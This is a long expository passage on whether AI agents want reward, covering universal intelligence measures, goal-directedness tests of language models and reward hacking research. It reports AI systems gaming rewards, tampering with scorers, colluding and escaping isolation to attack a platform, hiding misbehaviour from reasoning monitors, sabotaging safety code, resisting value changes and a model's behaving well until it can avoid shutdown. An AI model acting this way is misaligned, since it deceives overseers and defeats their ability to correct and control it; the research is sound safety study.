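An agent can't show this ability unless it knows what the goal is. An examiner can explain a puzzle to a person, but not to a dog or a simple machine, so Legg and Hutter use reward, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, and the examiner decides what brings reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score may mean that the agent couldn't do the task, or only that it hadn't worked out what the task was.

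An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Rewards can't be negative, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't need a discount factor. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.

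Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts eight times as much as one that takes 13. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. In one of their examples, a man points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or no?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by saying no, but would do badly across most simple environments.

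On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment among many. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward does better, since it can find some pattern to exploit in almost any environment. AIXI, the theoretical agent in Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, scores highest. It uses the measure's weights as its starting beliefs about which environment it is in. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate these scores exactly.

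Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random below all others, except for any that are "actively trying to perform badly".

### Agents that avoid reward

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, studied the agents that this remark leaves out. They allowed rewards between −1 and 1, and gave every agent a *dual*, which acts as the original would if it mistook each reward for a punishment of the same size and each punishment for a reward. They proved that, under a certain condition,

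Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

The condition is that every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which all the rewards have the opposite sign. Suppose an agent is in one environment and its dual is in the mirror image. The dual treats each reward as if it had the opposite sign, so it acts just as the original does. But it receives the opposite rewards, so its total is the negative of the original's. Since mirror images have equal weight, the dual's overall score is also the negative of the original's. Alexander and Hutter also showed how to alter a reference machine to meet the condition, by starting every program with a bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards.

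An example with two equally weighted environments illustrates the result. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives −1. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Three agents play 100 rounds in each environment, starting with A. After the first round, the seeker always chooses the action that gives 1, the avoider always chooses the action that gives −1, and the third agent keeps choosing A.

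| Agent | Total where A pays 1 | Total where B pays 1 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 100 | 98 | 0.99 |
| Avoider | −98 | −100 | −0.99 |
| Always A | 100 | −100 | 0 |

With more rounds, the seeker's average approaches 1 and the avoider's approaches −1. After one round, both agents know the reward for each action. The avoider needs this knowledge as much as the seeker, because guessing would give it an average of about 0. As the replacement argument implies, someone could turn the avoider into a seeker without teaching it anything new about the environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already observed that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. They called the agent with the lowest possible score AIXI's "twin sister".

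Alexander and Hutter don't regard the negative score as a mistake, but they suggest that anyone who wants to give the avoider credit can ignore the minus sign. They compare the avoider to someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test. They say ignoring the sign would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They consider both versions valid, because the signed score measures performance and the unsigned one measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

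This is a reasonable convention for an engineer, who wants to know how well an agent will do the job it is rewarded for. An engineer who could recognise an avoider could even use it by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter show that for some reference machines that meet their condition, no program can reliably determine from an agent's description whether its score is positive or negative. They don't know whether any reference machine that meets the condition avoids this problem.

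Even if we ignore the minus sign, the measure still depends on the agent's goals. Alexander and Hutter describe an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each environment and then acts either as the original agent or as its dual. If one of these skilfully seeks reward and the other skilfully avoids it, the agent acts with great skill every time, but its average score is 0. They also prove that any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards scores 0. An agent that always picks A may have learned nothing, or it may know the reward for both actions and prefer A because it turns on a lamp. A machine that designed brilliant paperclip factories but ignored its reward signal would score 0, as would a machine that did nothing.

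Universal intelligence is a good definition of skill at getting reward, but a poor definition of the intelligence that Bostrom had in mind. Using universal intelligence scores as evidence that intelligent agents want reward would be circular, because an agent that doesn't want reward can only get a high score by luck.

### The choice of reference machine

An agent's score also depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter knew this, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple. Switching machines changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can still make a very large difference to the weights.

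In an extreme example from Leike and Hutter, the reference machine makes one environment so easy to describe that it has 99.9% of the weight. The agent's first action in this environment leads to either the maximum reward forever ("heaven") or no reward forever ("hell"). An agent that starts with the right action scores at least 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores at most 0.001, whatever they do afterwards. A version of AIXI built for a different reference machine might well choose wrongly. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

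The choice of machine can also make AIXI itself behave stupidly, because it determines AIXI's initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter describe a version that is almost certain it will never get any more reward if it departs from some routine. It sticks to the routine as long as it expects at least a little reward from it, so it never learns that the belief is false. If its task is to predict a string of 0s and 1s and the routine gets one in three right, it does worse than guessing by coin toss. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration to AIXI can ease this problem. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore enough must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

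They call these reference machines unnatural, which they surely are, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could insist on a machine that needs only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Alexander and Hutter offer their mirror-image condition as one sensible requirement. It rules out a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where every agent gets the maximum reward, but it still allows many different machines.

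Alexander and Hutter suggest that this choice could be useful. For example, someone who wants to measure intelligence at chess could pick a machine on which chess is especially easy to program. That seems sensible, but the score then depends on which tasks the examiner considers important as well as on whether the agent wants reward.

### How hard language models try

Researchers can't test an agent in infinitely many environments, but they can compare what it does with what it is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a goal it has been given. Their formula is

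goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, a model using its full ability would average 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score the full 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

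This formula works well for the avoider. If a separate test shows that the avoider knows which action gives reward, its full-ability result is 0.99 and its goal-directedness is −0.99/0.99 = −1. The minus sign now reflects only what the avoider wants, because its knowledge is measured separately.

The hard part is finding out what a model could do at full ability. In the tower task, the model can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors on a separate task where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

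In another task, the model was told the height of each block and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a one-in-five chance of an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appearing. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

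Most of the models didn't use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest overall. On the task with random actions and distractions, both were close to fully goal-directed, though neither did the task perfectly.

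The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the test seems to measure something fairly stable. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Its performance rose with encouragement and fell with discouragement, but even when encouraged it fell well short of its estimated ability. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five models. Telling a model that its task was futile or meaningless reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its work, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects.

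Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly consistent and predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. They also correlated modestly, between 0.33 and 0.41, with another language model's ratings of the work. But these reports don't separate wanting from ability very well. When the models rated different aspects of their motivation, interest, challenge and value formed one group, and mastery and fear formed another. The two groups correlated at 0.66, so models tended to report wanting to do the tasks they thought they could do.

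The tests of goal-directedness have a subtler form of this problem, because they measure ability by how well a model does on the smaller tasks. Suppose a lazy model measures each block only once in every task. Its estimates are just as poor when estimating is its only job, so the researchers would mistake its laziness for a lack of ability and conclude that it was trying as hard as it could. An avoider that also sabotaged the smaller tasks would look incompetent.

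Everitt and colleagues acknowledge assuming that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. The drop in measurements supports this assumption, especially since they found that longer conversations didn't explain the drop. They also have to assume that a model understands how the smaller tasks fit together. Their records suggest that the models nearly always did, although in three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

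The test also assesses a model only against the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and taking only one measurement could be a competent way to pursue those goals instead.

### Working out which goal an agent has

Another approach is to look for a goal that explains an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this by building a set of imaginary agents for any proposed goal, from the least successful possible to the most successful, each as random as its level of success allows. The real agent counts as directed at the goal to the extent that one of these imaginary agents predicts its behaviour. Since the set includes agents that do as badly as possible, the seeker and the avoider both score highly for the goal of reward. Everitt and colleagues object that this kind of measure still mixes goal-directedness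 with ability, because an agent that tries hard but often blunders is difficult to predict.

Somebody also has to propose the goal. If we watched the three agents only where A is rewarded, we couldn't tell the seeker from the agent that always picks A. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this difficulty is general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one that isn't. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well somebody's model fits the system.

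This conclusion is too strong. Swapping the payments separates the seeker from the agent that always picks A, and giving the mouse some bread would show whether it wants only cheese. But it is true that no finite number of experiments can rule out every alternative, and that a test can only distinguish between goals the experimenter has thought of.

An agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes. They trained a much smaller network to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from a mistaken picture of the maze rather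 than a failure to pursue the goal. With only four possible moves, some of these matches must be due to chance. The reconstruction was also rough, identifying about 70% of the squares correctly, and the researchers had limited success in changing the model's moves by altering that internal activity.

In the same experiments, the model also behaved in ways that the official goal didn't explain. Some mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A measure based only on reaching the exit would count this as a small loss of skill.

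Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure tendencies like this separately from ability. In their model, more ability is always better, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak, so each question has an ideal range. They estimate a tendency with questions so easy that ability should hardly matter, which is again an assumption about ability. For some tasks, tendencies and abilities together predicted a system's results better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covers 28 tendencies, many of which the researchers say are irrelevant to a given task. The clearest gain in prediction came from measuring the tendency to answer without enough information, on tests where half the questions had no answer in the text.

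One question in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. If we assume that the agent wants the highest average payout, a very cautious system will choose wrongly and so will a very reckless one. Without that assumption, taking the certain $10 can be sensible, for example for a person who needs $10 for the bus home.

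## Whether training on reward produces good values

The owner of the office robot chose its reward, but she could still be wrong about its goals in two ways. First, the reward may be faulty. If she gives the robot 1 for every can it drops into the recycling bin, it may learn to tip the bin over and collect the same cans again, because that earns it more reward. Second, the robot may learn the wrong goal even if the reward is only for cans. If all the cans in the office were red while it was learning, then in a new office it might put someone's red scarf in the bin.

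AI safety researchers call the first kind of failure specification gaming or reward hacking, and the second goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes (2025), in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks that most of the ways a reinforcement learner can end up with the wrong aims fall into one of these two categories. They need different remedies. A better reward would stop the robot tipping out the bin, while training it with cans of other colours would teach it to leave the scarf alone. Whether wanting reward is good matters only if training makes agents want reward, which is doubtful.

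### Reward as a teacher

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents usually won't want reward for its own sake. In one of his examples, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". She becomes keener on pizza and on her friends, but few of those thoughts were about reward, so reward doesn't become her main goal.

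Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, the family that includes DeepSeek's. In the simplest version, when an agent takes action a in situation s and then gets a return of G, the policy's parameters θ change by

Δθ = αG ∇ log π(a | s)

The last part is the direction that makes the action more likely next time, and αG is how far the parameters move in that direction. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so the agent doesn't have to observe it or even know that it exists.

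Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish away. Once the robot understands the button, it could seize it and press it all day. But its training strengthened habits about rubbish rather than buttons. The robot might also predict that pressing the button would make it care only about buttons, and leave the button alone because the rubbish would then pile up.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it puts rubbish away, an agent that wants tidy rooms will do as well in training as one that wants reward. Selecting for an outcome also does not always produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected people for having descendants and many people use contraception.

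Another objection is that a robot using Q-learning must eventually discover how good the button is, because Q-learning provably finds the optimal values. But the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did this would soon wreck itself. A robot that never presses the button may never learn how good it is, just as a person can avoid becoming addicted to cocaine by never taking any.

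This is a convincing argument against some researchers' assumption that agents want reward *by definition*, but it doesn't show that no agent will want it. Turner proposed testing this by offering an agent a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. An agent that reliably chooses the reward wants it in the sense that matters here.

### An agent that controls what it sees

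Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an agent that would certainly fail this test. They based it on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical reward maximiser, and gave it access to a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. The reward is one of those inputs, so the agent can set it to the maximum of 1 at every step.

At first the agent isn't sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r be the average reward it expects per step without using the box. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P per step. If it doesn't, it can expect at most r when there is a box, and at most 1 when there isn't, which makes

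Pr + (1 − P)

The agent will therefore use the box by the time P is greater than 1/(2 − r). It needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 91% sure if honest work brings 0.9. An agent that gets more reward from honest work takes longer to cheat, but it will cheat once it has learned enough about its surroundings.

An agent that wants something other than reward may still use the box to manipulate its own inputs. Ring and Orseau think that an agent with a goal defined by what it observes would use the box to produce the observations that count as success. An agent that wants to predict its inputs would feed itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

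An agent that has set its own reward to 1 could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike someone incapacitated by drugs, it can still reason and take in information. They also consider what happens if the environment can alter or delete the agent's program. The agent could then lose its reward, so anyone who might switch it off would be a threat. In the simplified case they analyse, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

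Turner accepts that AIXI would behave like this, but his argument is about a different kind of agent. AIXI judges a plan by how much reward it will bring, whereas Turner's robot acts on tendencies that past rewards have built up. Byrnes describes an agent between these extremes, which plans ahead but judges its plans with a learned value function. Such an agent can reject a plan that it knows would be rewarding, as people sometimes do. A person who has never taken an addictive drug can understand exactly what it would do to her brain's reward system and still think taking it is a terrible idea. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding.

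Byrnes extended this to the button in the discussion below his essay. Suppose a wire runs from the button through a wall to the agent's reward circuit. An agent that has learned to value the button would probably try to take control of the button. But it might be horrified by the idea of cutting into the wall and joining the wires, since that would destroy what it values most. One reader thought this too delicate to rely on, because a dim agent would be satisfied with videos of the button and a slightly cleverer one might go for the wire instead. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would find that videos bring no reward and lose interest in them. He agreed that an agent that once tried the wire would want to do it again.

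An agent that wants the button and an agent that wants the reward both have a reason to take the button from the person holding it, so the difference between them matters little to her.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed an agent pursuing something other than its reward in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right.

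The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged monsters skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, which showed that they had learned a different aim. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had taught the agents which one their designers meant. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

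In another game from the same study, an agent earned reward by opening chests with keys it collected. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every one helped it earn more. When the researchers supplied far more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, having come to treat keys as something close to a final goal rather than only a means to the reward.

These were small networks that understood no language, so nobody could tell them to fetch the coin. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the reason for the failure still applies. If two aims earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't determine which one the agent acquires.

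### Agents and their scorer

Unlike the CoinRun agents, language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that this weakens his original argument. If a model sometimes reasons about how to get a high reward, and this helps it get one, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner also worries that models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and may behave that way as a result.

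He still saw little evidence that models want reward itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem passes the test in an unintended way, but it doesn't tamper with the reward. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages from flattery to rewriting its own reward, and it rewrote the reward in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. In a comment on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a reader offered a possible counterexample, in which a model that had to speed up a program altered the timer to always show 0.

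An incident in July 2026 provides much more evidence. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly isolated, were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they began working together, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for the safety group Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

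The agents remained interested in the scorer after finding the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the security footage. She hadn't expected them to study the scorer so "obsessively".

An agent that cared only about cybersecurity would have had no reason to think so much about the scorer. This behaviour is closer to wanting reward than anything in CoinRun. It happened in an evaluation, where a score normally doesn't change the model, so the agents presumably acquired their interest in the scorer during training.

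The agents may have cared more about passing than about getting a high score. According to Greenblatt, they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, and someone who only wants to pass an exam would also worry about the examiner. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that the investigation also recorded agents that refused to take part and agents that helped others at no benefit to themselves. An agent that wanted only its own reward wouldn't do either. Nearly all the activity came from one unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, so other models may have different motives.

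Nobody has yet shown how training produced this preoccupation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate where the motives in such cases come from.

### Maximising the wrong reward

If an agent does want its reward, whether that is good depends on what the reward is, and designers often get it wrong. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, introduces this problem to students with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter.

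In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The researchers had used points as a stand-in for winning, which works for human players because they usually want to race.

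Suppose the owner of an office robot wants a tidy office and gives the robot 1 point for each can it drops in the bin. The robot earns 10 points by collecting ten cans from people's desks. It also earns 10 points by tipping out a bin of ten cans and putting them back, though this leaves the office no tidier. If it does this and then collects one can from a desk, it earns 11 points, which is more than a robot earns by clearing ten cans from desks.

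The same trick works for almost any reward that differs from what its designer wants. If two behaviours earn the same reward but one is worse, adding a little reward to the worse one will make the agent prefer it. The designer is safe only if the agent can't find the worse behaviour or can't carry it out. A robot too weak to lift the bin would have kept the office tidy. Greater competence can therefore make an agent behave worse even when its reward and aim stay the same.

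Language models also cheat. Brennan and colleagues describe reasoning models that sometimes edited the board when they couldn't beat a chess program by ordinary play. They also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it also rewarded models for concealing it.

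### From cheating to wider misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that cheats on coding tests is otherwise well behaved. They trained a language model on additional text describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. One trick was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could run.

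The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do badly on unrelated tests of its conduct. Nobody had rewarded it for sabotage or deception, but when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses involved private reasoning about how to appear well-meaning while hiding worse aims.

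Ordinary safety training helped only partly. The model behaved well in conversations like those it had been trained on, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. Three other changes worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last change reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

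The likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, so when training rewarded it for doing something it understood as wrong, it became more like those people. Permission to cheat removed the association between cheating and dishonesty, just as a card player can bluff in poker but wouldn't lie to a friend. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't alone have determined which values the model learned. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes an agent, and it gives developers a little more control than they might have expected.

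The researchers made the cheats easy to discover, so their results show what can follow from cheating, but not how often it does. The effect also depends on what the model had already learned about cheating from text. A reinforcement learner that was never trained on text would have no such associations, and it might cheat without becoming worse in other ways, or become worse for different reasons.

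Agents can also help one another to cheat. Greenblatt reports that in the July 2026 incident, one agent decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, and they quickly found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. The first agent passed its work to an agent with a larger budget, and that agent directed a significant part of the research into how to cheat. A developer who tests agents one at a time could easily miss this behaviour.

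### Learning the trade-offs that an environment rewards

If training can teach bad conduct, it can presumably teach good conduct too. Brennan and colleagues study this with a model of selection in which many copies of an agent must repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule. Those that take the action the environment rewards are copied, and the rest disappear.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and that each successful copy leaves two copies while each failed copy leaves none. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, they all vanish the first time the environment rewards the rule. If half of them choose each action, their number stays the same. The best division is for 80% to choose the task and 20% the rule, which makes their number grow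 by about 21% per generation in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time on average.

In this model, selection favours agents that follow a rule as often as their environment rewards them for it. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people supply the rewards, and they also let an agent learn the right frequencies from experience. For example, an agent might count how often each action has brought reward, starting from one each, and choose actions in proportion to those counts. After people have rewarded it 100 times for following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it then trains somewhere that rewards only the task, it will break the rule about 10% of the time after ten more occasions, and half the time after 100.

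The longer an agent has learned from people's rewards, the harder its good conduct is to undo, but some violations appear long before its usual behaviour changes. An agent that forgets its early experience loses its good conduct sooner. Brennan and colleagues also consider building in a prohibition that no experience can remove. This is safer when a single violation would be a disaster, but a mistaken prohibition would also be permanent.

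They tested some of these ideas on small neural networks and don't claim that language models learn in the same way. Selection in the model is also much harsher than ordinary training, since a copy that fails once is eliminated. The most important limitation, which they acknowledge, is that a badly designed environment can socialise an agent towards bad conduct just as effectively. For example, an agent that learned from a thief's rewards would pick up the thief's trade-offs.

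### What language models prefer

Another way to find out what values training has produced is to ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models hundreds of pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and had them say which one they preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ², and the probability that a language model prefers A to B is

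Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

Among these models, preferences seem to become more coherent as capability increases. The more capable models were more decisive, their preferences between gambles came closer to what expected utility theory requires, and they more often picked the outcome with the highest utility when answering open questions. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

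The content of the preferences was less reassuring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives differently by nationality, and its answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to having their values changed later, and their preferences were more alike. Similar training data is a simpler explanation for this similarity than convergence on moral truth, which a moral realist might hope for, and it is hard to believe that a person's nationality truly determines how much their life is worth.

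There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The ten-to-one ratio comes from fitting curves on which each further life adds less utility than the last, and such curves turn a modest difference in utility into a large ratio of lives. Even a model that weighs all lives equally has to choose an option, so small associations with a country's name could look like a considered preference. Choosing between sentences is also very different from acting on them. The study used finished models, which had learned from both human text and reward, so we can't tell from it which was responsible. But it does count against the idea that values improve automatically as they become more coherent. Preferences can be perfectly coherent and still cruel, just as the axioms for writing a goal as a reward allow bad goals as easily as good ones.

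### Adjusting the reward along the way

If designers can't write a good reward at first, they might let people correct it over time. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose this for future agents that would learn mainly from their own experience over months or years. They think current language models depend too much on people judging an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, people could judge a cake recipe by eating the cake instead of asking an expert whether the recipe looks good. Rewarding results also lets an agent discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected.

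Many results in the world can be measured, including exam marks, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent built to maximise just one of these would not reliably do what its users want. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the measurements according to the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could then be used to improve the combination. The agent would learn from many measurements, with a small amount of human feedback used to determine which ones count.

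Suppose a user asks for help with fitness, and the reward for each day is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours slept. A plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 25, while one with 10,000 steps and 8 hours earns 18, so the assistant recommends the first. After a week the user complains of exhaustion. If the network now multiplies the hours of sleep by four, the first plan earns 40 and the second 42, and the assistant changes its advice. The user never had to specify how much sleep is worth in steps, and probably couldn't have.

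Changing the reward when it causes problems is a better idea than the examples of boats and bins may suggest, because somebody noticed the problem in each of them. People manage one another in much the same way. A company that pays its sales staff per sale changes the scheme when they start selling to customers who can't pay. Silver and Sutton say that people could show concern about an agent told to make paperclips, and have its reward changed, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that an agent that learns from experience could recognise when it is upsetting people and stop, whereas a fixed system would carry on. The time real experiments take might also slow any attempt by AI to improve itself.

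They don't claim to have solved the problem. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that agents which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. Silver said in a podcast, which Byrnes quotes, that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research.

### Byrnes's objections

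Byrnes agrees that future AI may learn mainly from experience, but he thinks the proposal would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die. His main objection is that reweighting the rewards doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous to maximise. The fitness assistant could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If that registers 100,000 steps, it scores higher than a real walk whenever steps count towards the reward. A more powerful assistant might force the user to exercise, or drug her so that she sleeps. One helping her learn Spanish might bribe the examiner.

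Byrnes argues that even if the user's complaints would change the reward, the agent would then have a reason to control her feedback. It can get good feedback by pleasing her, but also by deceiving or threatening her. This is the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the agent manipulates a person instead of its own observations. Adding a second level of learning moves the problem from the step counter to the user, who is harder to fool but can still be fooled.

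He accepts that trial and error has worked well so far. When an agent steers a boat in circles, researchers switch it off, change the reward and try again. But he expects this to fail once an agent can plan around it. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects to be switched off for misbehaving can prepare, most simply by behaving well until it no longer has to. Researchers need to see what is wrong with a reward to correct it, and a capable agent might have a reason to hide that.

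Byrnes thinks the kindness of most people and most language models is not a good reason to expect kindness from agents that learn almost everything from reward. In his example, someone with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream can learn where to get it and how long it takes. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do the same as Ahmed, especially if they like him, because they find fitting in rewarding in itself. An agent whose reward is a step count would learn the facts without feeling the pull. Language models begin by imitating human text, so they pick up human habits, including kindness. Byrnes thinks this is some real evidence that current models are well-meaning, but that it won't carry over to agents that learn almost everything from reward.

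Developers could limit the agent to short-term rewards, such as the user's fitness in the next hour. It would then have little reason to plan a takeover. But it would also be unable to make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main advantages of their approach.

### Whether correction can keep up

One reader replied that human feedback does fix these examples, because an agent that is still forming its values is too weak to threaten anyone successfully, and any attempt would bring bad feedback. If the agent later turned to threats, the reader argued, the cause would be a failure of learning rather than of the reward. Byrnes answered that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still learns when to sacrifice it. He expects a capable agent to keep looking for better strategies in the same way, so early lessons about threats might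 not last.

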